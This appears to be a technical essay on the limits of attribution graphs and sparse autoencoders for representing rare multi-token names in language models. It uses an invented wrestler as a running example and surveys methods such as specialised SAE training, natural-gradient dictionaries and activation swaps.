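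People mislabel features from examples even when the subject is very simple. Ameisen and colleagues studied how models add two-digit numbers, where they could check a feature's response to every possible pair. Before they checked, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Surnames have no comparable list of inputs, so someone could easily label a feature that responds to Dravchenko and three other wrestlers as Ukrainian wrestlers, or as the most famous of the four.

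### Automated labels

Fully annotating a graph can take a researcher one to two hours, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, the language model GPT-5 mini writes a description of each feature and then sorts the features into groups. Under its instructions, a description should include any person or place that recurs in the examples, even in a minority of them.

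The grouping instructions could undo this for a name that spans several tokens. They forbid groups for fragments of words, and a later step dissolves any that remain. This rule makes sense for most prompts, where a group for words starting with "ill" would be clutter. But if the dictionary's only features for Dravchenko are for "av" and "chenko", the rule would remove his name from the annotated graph.

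Birardi and Paulo name features using fixed rules instead of a language model. They measure each feature's activity on several related prompts, and if it responds mainly to content words, they name it after the token on which it is most active. This works well for a Texas feature that peaks on "Texas". A dedicated feature for Dravchenko would presumably peak on "chenko", the token that completes his name, and so be named "chenko". The method also merges features with the same name and role, so it could combine the man's feature with one for the surname ending and lose the dictionary's distinction between them.

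Automated labelling has nevertheless produced an example that resembles the Dravchenko problem. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* applied its method to 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, used a language model to pick ten of the graphs for human review, and presented two of those as interesting. One is for the prompt "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which names a short film. Gemma-2-2B continues with "Animated". The graph has groups for several competing award categories, including animation and documentary, which suggests that the model promotes several continuations in parallel. The graph doesn't show whether the model recognised the film or would have promoted the same categories for any unfamiliar title.

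### Features that stay off

Attribution graphs normally show only active features, but a name can affect the answer by keeping a feature inactive. Suppose that the surname alone would activate both wrestling and judo features, and that recalling Dravchenko suppresses the judo ones. The graph would show a path to wrestling but omit the judo features and the edges that suppressed them, so an analyst would see no sign that judo had been an alternative.

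In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known entities suppress the "can't answer" features, and researchers met this problem when studying them. To find which inactive features mattered, they paired a prompt about a known entity, such as Michael Jordan, with one about an unknown entity, such as the invented Michael Batkin, and looked at features active on at least one of the two. Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs to be important in many future analyses. They also suggest searching for inactive features that would switch on if a single active feature were removed.

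An analyst could compare Dravchenko with an invented athlete who has a similar surname. Any judo feature that is active for the invented athlete but not for Dravchenko would be worth adding to his graph. But if something specific to Dravchenko suppresses the judo feature and the dictionary has no feature for it, the suppression will come from an error node.

### Frozen attention

An attribution graph built with frozen attention shows what information moves between positions, but not why it moves. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally", and when the word "Aunt" appears again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't show that attention went to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt". In another example, a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the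 answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model picked the right option.

Missing MLP features seem likely to be a bigger problem than frozen attention when a model joins the fragments of a name. In Llama2-7B, Busigin and Pinter found that nearly all of the useful signal for joining split words lay in the value vectors, which are what attention copies, and very little in the attention weights. An attribution graph keeps this copied content, so it can include an edge from "Dr" to a feature at "chenko" even though it doesn't explain the attention weight on "Dr". The MLP then combines the fragments, and if the transcoder has no feature for that combination, the result goes into the error node.

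That evidence comes from isolated words, so attention could matter more for names in full sentences. It may also matter more at the next step, when the model moves information about Dravchenko from "chenko" to "of". Ferrando and colleagues found that the heads that copy facts from a name attend to it more when the entity is known. If recognition works partly by increasing this attention, the graph will include the extra information that reaches "of", but no edge will connect that information to the features that increased the attention.

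The other losses probably matter less than missing features, or depend on them. An analyst can lower the pruning threshold, relabel a group or add an inactive feature, but only if the dictionary has the features needed. A broken chain is itself a missing feature, in one layer or at one position.

The claim that graphs lose rare names more often than common ones is an inference from the link between frequency and coverage and from the way the graph handles errors. The experiments here don't measure the loss directly. A direct test would compare common and rare names with the same number of tokens, and measure how much of the influence from the name's final token comes from error nodes.

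### What a partial graph can still reveal

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that the examples they published were the successes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that error nodes are often too prevalent for researchers to trace the important part of a computation.

The defence of incomplete attribution graphs is that they can still reveal a real mechanism, as long as experiments on the original model confirm it. Hanna and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B with the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The most likely answer was "Austin", at 44%. When they reversed and strengthened the features for Texas and activated those for California, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%. The graph had correctly shown the state as an intermediate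 step, even though it left much of the computation unexplained.

Another comparison suggests that a small part of a graph may be enough to redirect a model's answer. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Birardi and Paulo grouped 458 features automatically. Counting only influence through the grouped features, the graph scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A human annotation of the same graph used 21 features and scored 0.70 and 0.30. In tests of redirecting prompts for each of the other 49 states to Austin, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times, the human groups 38 times, and random features never.

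*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a similar result. When Qwen-3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", features for "accountant" are already active. They account for only a small part of the influence on "an", but turning such features off made the correct article less likely in cases like this one.

These experiments are good evidence for the mechanisms they tested, but a feature's direct effect on another feature is less informative, because with attention frozen it has to match the graph exactly or almost exactly. The real test is whether later features and the answer also change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative values to change the answer, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They suspect their features capture only part of each mechanism.

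A successful intervention also can't show that the missing part was unimportant. In the invented graph for Dravchenko, suppressing the athlete features would lower the wrestling feature's preactivation from 10 to 7. If the model then stopped answering "wrestling", those features would have mattered, but the model might still have used stored information about him. Suppressing the sport feature as well would leave only the error node's contribution of 5. If the model still answered "wrestling", the analyst would know that something outside the visible features was enough to produce the answer, but not whether it was stored information about Dravchenko or a guess from his surname.

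## Methods for recovering rare names

Researchers have tried to recover rare concepts by training a dictionary on more text about one subject, by speeding up its learning from few examples, and by adding features. These methods address different reasons for a missing name, so a method may fix one problem while the name stays missing for another reason. An analyst interested in a single name may learn more by intervening in the language model directly.

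### More text about one subject

A concept that is rare on the web can be common in the right collection of text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used this to train specialised SAEs. They took a small sample of text on a subject, searched a large corpus for similar passages, and continued training an existing SAE on the results.

In their physics experiment, they started with 9,200 tokens from research papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of web text. They compared several search methods. BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the sample and gives more weight to rare words. Dense retrieval turns passages into vectors with a neural network and picks those closest to the sample. TracIn reranks the results of either method by comparing gradients:

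$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$$

Here $z$ is a passage, $z'$ is the sample, and $L$ is the SAE's loss. If the product is positive, a small training step on the passage also lowers the loss on the sample.

All of these methods produced a better SAE for physics papers than continued training on the whole web corpus. Dense retrieval beat BM25, whose results got much worse on physics text in a different format. TracIn improved dense retrieval slightly. BM25 could still be useful for a name because it favours passages that contain "Dravchenko" itself, while dense retrieval might return articles about better-known wrestlers.

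Muhamed and colleagues also listed, for each feature, the ten tokens whose probability it raises most, then counted how many of the tokens at each frequency appeared on at least one list. With dense retrieval, the specialised SAE's lists included a much larger share of rare tokens, many of them physics terms. But this measure can't detect a feature for Dravchenko, because no single token stands for him.

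In their other main experiment, they removed gender-related features from a classifier that had learned to identify professions from biographies of male professors and female nurses, and so relied partly on gender. They then measured accuracy for men and women in each profession. Accuracy in the worst of these four groups was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones, which they had trained on 8 million tokens retrieved with just five biographies. Retraining the classifier almost eliminated the difference, with accuracies of 89.0% and 89.5%. Gender is also a very common concept, so these figures are less relevant to rare names than the finding that the specialised features accounted for some of the classifier's behaviour that the general SAEs had left in error nodes.

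Retrieval raises a name's frequency but can't create new mentions of it. Suppose a corpus of 8 billion tokens mentions Dravchenko eight times, and a search collects all eight mentions in 10 million tokens about wrestling. His frequency rises from one to 800 per billion. If the threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured also applied here, a dictionary would need roughly 1.25 million alive features, rather than a billion, to have an even chance of including one for him. But it would still have only eight examples to learn his direction from. An analyst could write more sentences about him, but a feature learned from those might represent only the spelling of his name.

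### More weight on the worst errors

Ordinary training on physics text still favours the most common physics concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst:

$$\tilde L(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss. The gradient of example $i$ gets the weight

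$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,tL_j}}$$

Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens. The last token of Dravchenko's name has a loss of 1, and the other 999 each have a loss of 0.1. The name token gets 0.1% of the weight in an ordinary average and 89% with $t = 10$. A token from garbled text with the same loss would get the same weight, because the loss depends only on the error, not on whether the token is of interest.

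In an SAE with 64 features for a very small language model, an extreme tilt reduced errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, adding a tilt to dense retrieval shifted the SAE's coverage further towards rare tokens. The features also became broader, which Muhamed and colleagues say improves detection but makes control less precise. A tilted loss might therefore reduce the error at "chenko" by improving a combination of broad features, without producing a feature for Dravchenko.

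These methods are less useful when the analyst doesn't know which name matters. Someone investigating the Dravchenko prompt can search for his name, and someone who expects questions about wrestlers can start with articles on wrestling. But someone who wants to find out which obscure people a model has learned about has no obvious sample to start from. The tilted loss doesn't need a list of names, but it can only help with names that occur in the training text. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an unrepresentative sample can leave out relevant concepts.

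### Equal learning rates for rare features

A feature that is active on few tokens also receives a small average gradient. The method that Vafaii and colleagues propose, called BeFOND, compensates for this with a natural gradient, which scales each step by how much it changes the probabilities the dictionary assigns to the data. For an isolated feature with frequency $\rho$, this amounts to dividing by $\rho$:

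$$\frac{1}{\rho}\,\rho\,(\phi-\phi^*) = \phi-\phi^*$$

For a whole dictionary $\Phi$, let $\mathbf{E}$ be a table of how often each feature is active, alone and together with each other feature. Vafaii and colleagues prove that

$$\text{ordinary: } \dot\Phi = -\eta\,(\Phi-\Phi^*)\,\mathbf{E}, \qquad \text{natural: } \dot\Phi = -\eta\,(\Phi-\Phi^*)$$

where $\dot\Phi$ is the rate of change. Under the natural gradient, the error on every feature shrinks at the same rate, however rare the feature is.

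The proof covers one batch of training data at a time, with the inferred activations held fixed. It also requires that the method's expected frequencies match those in the batch. If the mismatch is at most a fraction $\epsilon$, the method is still guaranteed at least $1-\epsilon$ of the full rate, by a suitable measure of error. However, $\Phi^*$ is the best dictionary for that particular batch, so if the batch doesn't mention Dravchenko, faster learning can't bring the dictionary closer to representing him. At one mention per billion tokens, only about one in 490,000 batches of 2,048 tokens would contain his name.

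On synthetic data, BeFOND's average F1 for the rarest quarter of features was 0.95, compared with 0.82 for matching pursuit. Changes to the training recipes raised the scores of three common kinds of SAE to 0.59, 0.73 and 0.85 in single runs, so part of BeFOND's advantage over SAEs comes from how researchers train them.

The data came from *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built by adding up known directions. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some of which tend to occur together and some of which can occur only with a more general one. They call it a lower-bound test because a method that fails when the data fit its assumptions exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. A method that succeeds here could still fail on a language model whose activity isn't a sum of fixed directions.

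The rarest features in SynthSAEBench are still 500,000 times as frequent as Dravchenko. They have a base frequency of one in 2,000 samples, so the recommended training run of 200 million samples would contain about 100,000 examples of each. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly cautions that results from another synthetic experiment, in which groups of features had target frequencies of 0.001 to 0.5, are not evidence about rare concepts in real language.

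Dictionary size was not a constraint in the rare-feature test, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary of only 4,096 features because dictionaries for real models are probably much too small to represent everything. At that size, they found that matching pursuit improved its reconstruction by using the overlap between directions, without learning the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that dictionaries of this size learn roughly the first 4,096 features on the list, which are broadly the most common, and treats the other 12,288 as outside the dictionary. Equal learning rates don't make room for those remaining features.

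Vafaii and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 524,288 features on 50 million tokens of activity from Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers using a single BeFOND feature averaged 78.9% accuracy over 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for the best of the common SAEs trained on the same amount of text. BeFOND had a larger advantage, 0.827 to 0.748, on a test of changing one attribute without disturbing others. These tests suggest the method produces useful features in a real model, but they don't measure coverage of rare names. A name that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 95% chance of being absent from 50 million. BeFOND also takes more compute to run, because it refines its estimate of the active features over several steps instead of computing them in one.

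### Larger dictionaries

Adding features directly addresses the lack of space, but it is expensive for a cross-layer transcoder because each feature writes to every later layer. With their open-source library, Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters and 16 layers. It has 65,536 features per layer, or about a million in total. With vectors of 2,048 numbers, the number of weights is about

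$$65{,}536 \times 2{,}048 \times (16 + 136) \approx 20 \text{ billion}$$

where 16 is the number of encoders and 136 is the number of pairs of layers that a feature can read from and write to. The transcoder is therefore about 20 times as large as the model it explains.

Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. The library divides the features between processors and, once few features are active, skips the calculations for the inactive ones. It also compresses the language model's saved activity, reducing storage from about 20 terabytes to 4. Another open tool, from the research group EleutherAI, recomputes the activity as needed instead of saving it.

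Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for their transcoders, but these averages don't show how well the transcoders represent rare names. The training text had only 300 million tokens. If Dravchenko's name appears at random once per billion tokens, there is a 74% chance that it never appeared in that text. A transcoder of the same design with a billion features would have about 20 trillion weights and would need far more text.

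### Explaining where attention goes

A complete dictionary would still leave a gap in the graph, because the usual method treats attention as fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by dividing each attention score between pairs of features. Before the final normalisation, a head's score for attending from position $q$ to position $k$ is

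$$s_{qk} = x_q^\top W x_k$$

where $W$ comes from the head's weights. If each vector is a sum of active features, a constant and a reconstruction error, the score becomes a sum of products. The largest products show which feature at $q$ and which feature at $k$ drew the head's attention.

In one of their examples with a multi-token name, a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", and Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sue". Features for "Mary" at the later position interact with features at "Sue" that represent a token following "Mary". Features for the name of an aunt or uncle are active at both positions and also raise the attention score. In a simpler example with "Aunt Sally", the researchers weakened the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" in the attention calculation of selected heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

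The second addition is a head loading, which shows how much of an edge each attention head carried. Head loadings are difficult to calculate directly for transcoders because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore use SAEs on the residual stream of every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. But effects through MLPs are then no longer linear, so an edge may describe only the prompt being analysed.

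For Dravchenko, such a graph could show whether a feature for recognised names at "chenko" makes "of" attend to that token. But the decomposition also depends on the dictionary, so if the information that draws attention is in the reconstruction error at "chenko", the graph will attribute that part of the score to an error node. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues traced attention to features for a correct answer at "1945". They couldn't fully explain how the model had computed those features, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores without an SAE and also reports how much of a score remains unexplained.

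### Swapping one vector between two names

An analyst can test without a dictionary whether an answer depends on the vector at the end of a name. The test uses two prompts that differ only in the name. Suppose Anton Brovchenko is an equally obscure judo athlete whose surname is also three tokens long and ends in "chenko". The analyst runs "Anton Dravchenko competes in the sport of" and saves the residual stream vector at "chenko" after a chosen layer. The analyst then runs the Brovchenko prompt, replaces the vector at the same token and layer with the saved one, and lets the model complete the prompt.

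The results in the table are invented. The last row uses a vector from the name Anton Gravchenko, which belongs to nobody. The log-odds are $\ln(p_{\text{wrestling}}/p_{\text{judo}})$, so a positive number means wrestling is more likely than judo.

| Prompt and vector at "chenko" | Wrestling | Judo | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dravchenko, unchanged | 60% | 10% | 1.79 |
| Brovchenko, unchanged | 15% | 55% | −1.30 |
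| Brovchenko, with Dravchenko's vector | 50% | 18% | 1.02 |
| Brovchenko, with Gravchenko's vector | 17% | 50% | −1.08 |

Dravchenko's vector closes most of the gap between the two unchanged prompts:

$$\frac{1.02-(-1.30)}{1.79-(-1.30)} \approx 75\%$$

Everything else in the Brovchenko prompt stayed the same, so the answer must depend on that vector. The invented name's vector closes only 7% of the gap, which makes it less likely that any unfamiliar surname ending in "chenko" would have the same effect. Several invented names would make a better control than one. The remaining 25% of the gap could come from information that reached later tokens before the chosen layer, or directly from "Dr" and "av".

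The test doesn't show which heads and MLPs used the vector afterwards, or how the model built it. The model may have retrieved a stored fact about Dravchenko, or guessed from an association between wrestling and surnames that begin with "Drav". The test also can't show whether the vector represents Dravchenko or only "wrestler", because either could produce the same table. To check, the analyst should repeat the swap with questions about birthplace, club and weight class, and compare the results with swaps from other wrestlers. If Dravchenko's vector changes each answer to the correct one for him, it probably contains more than his sport.

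An analyst can also train a probe, without a dictionary, to separate Dravchenko from similar wrestlers. His rarity on the web is less of an obstacle than in dictionary training, because the analyst can write as many sentences about him as the probe needs. But the analyst must know the name in advance, and a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects.

Some supervised methods combine a probe with a swap. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) used one such method, DAS, to look for separate parts of the vector that represent a city's country and its continent. DAS reached about 95% accuracy in the first seven layers, while the best SAE reached about 70%, no better than ordinary neurons. Information can therefore be separable in the vector even when the available dictionaries fail to separate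 it.

### Testing whether the reconstruction keeps the name

A related swap can test whether the dictionary has lost the information about Dravchenko. The analyst first finds questions about him that the model answers correctly more often than chance, then replaces the vector $x$ at "chenko" with the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat x$, leaves every other position unchanged, and asks the questions again. If the model still answers correctly, the active features together contain enough information to answer the questions, even if none of them is dedicated to Dravchenko.

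The result needs two comparisons. Replacing $x$ with the vector from an invented name shows how much the answer depends on that position. If the answer doesn't change, the model must be getting its information elsewhere, so a successful reconstruction proves nothing. Adding a random error as large as the reconstruction error shows whether any disturbance of that size would do the same damage.

Suppose the log-odds for wrestling in the Dravchenko prompt are 1.79 with the original vector, −0.22 with the invented name's vector and 0 with the reconstruction. The share of the effect that survives is

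$$\frac{0-(-0.22)}{1.79-(-0.22)} \approx 11\%$$

If the log-odds with a random error are 1.52, 87% remains. In that case, the size of the error alone doesn't explain the damage, and the reconstruction has lost something the answer depends on.

For a transcoder, the equivalent is to remove the reconstruction error from the MLP outputs at "chenko". The analyst should do this at several layers at once, because the residual stream could otherwise still carry the same information from another layer. This would directly test whether the error nodes at the name affect the answer.

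The closest published test uses cities. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* replaced the model's vectors with SAE reconstructions and tested whether the model still gave the correct country and continent for each city. Every reconstruction reduced accuracy, although in one comparison an SAE from OpenAI caused a drop of only about 5%. Low reconstruction error did not reliably mean a small loss of accuracy. One SAE trained to preserve the model's later computation had among the highest errors but reduced accuracy about as little as SAEs with lower errors. No one appears to have published a version of this test for rare names of several tokens.

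There is some evidence that such names would do worse. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that reconstruction error is lower for more frequent token sequences. It also found that the vector for a whole prompt is often very similar to the vector for its last token alone, so the part that identifies Dravchenko may be small and easy to lose.

Work on other kinds of model shows why the position and the controls matter. In a model that processes images and text, *Line of Sight* (2025) replaced only the vectors for image tokens and found a slight loss of accuracy. Replacing the vectors at every token reduced accuracy almost to chance, probably because the SAE's training text differed from the test questions. If an analyst replaced the whole Dravchenko prompt, a similar failure could have nothing to do with his name. In models that keep a running memory, *WriteSAE* (2026) found that replacing what certain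 features wrote to the memory with random content of the same size did over 40 times as much damage as deleting it. A random control can therefore make a poor reconstruction look good, so the analyst should also compare the reconstruction with deleting the vector or using an average one.

Only running the model on the reconstruction can show whether the heads that carry Dravchenko's sport to "of" still retrieve "wrestling". Training a new probe on the reconstructions isn't enough, because the probe can adapt to a distorted version of his vector, while the heads have fixed weights. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which designs SAEs to keep such probes accurate, notes that its guarantees don't extend to the model's own later layers.
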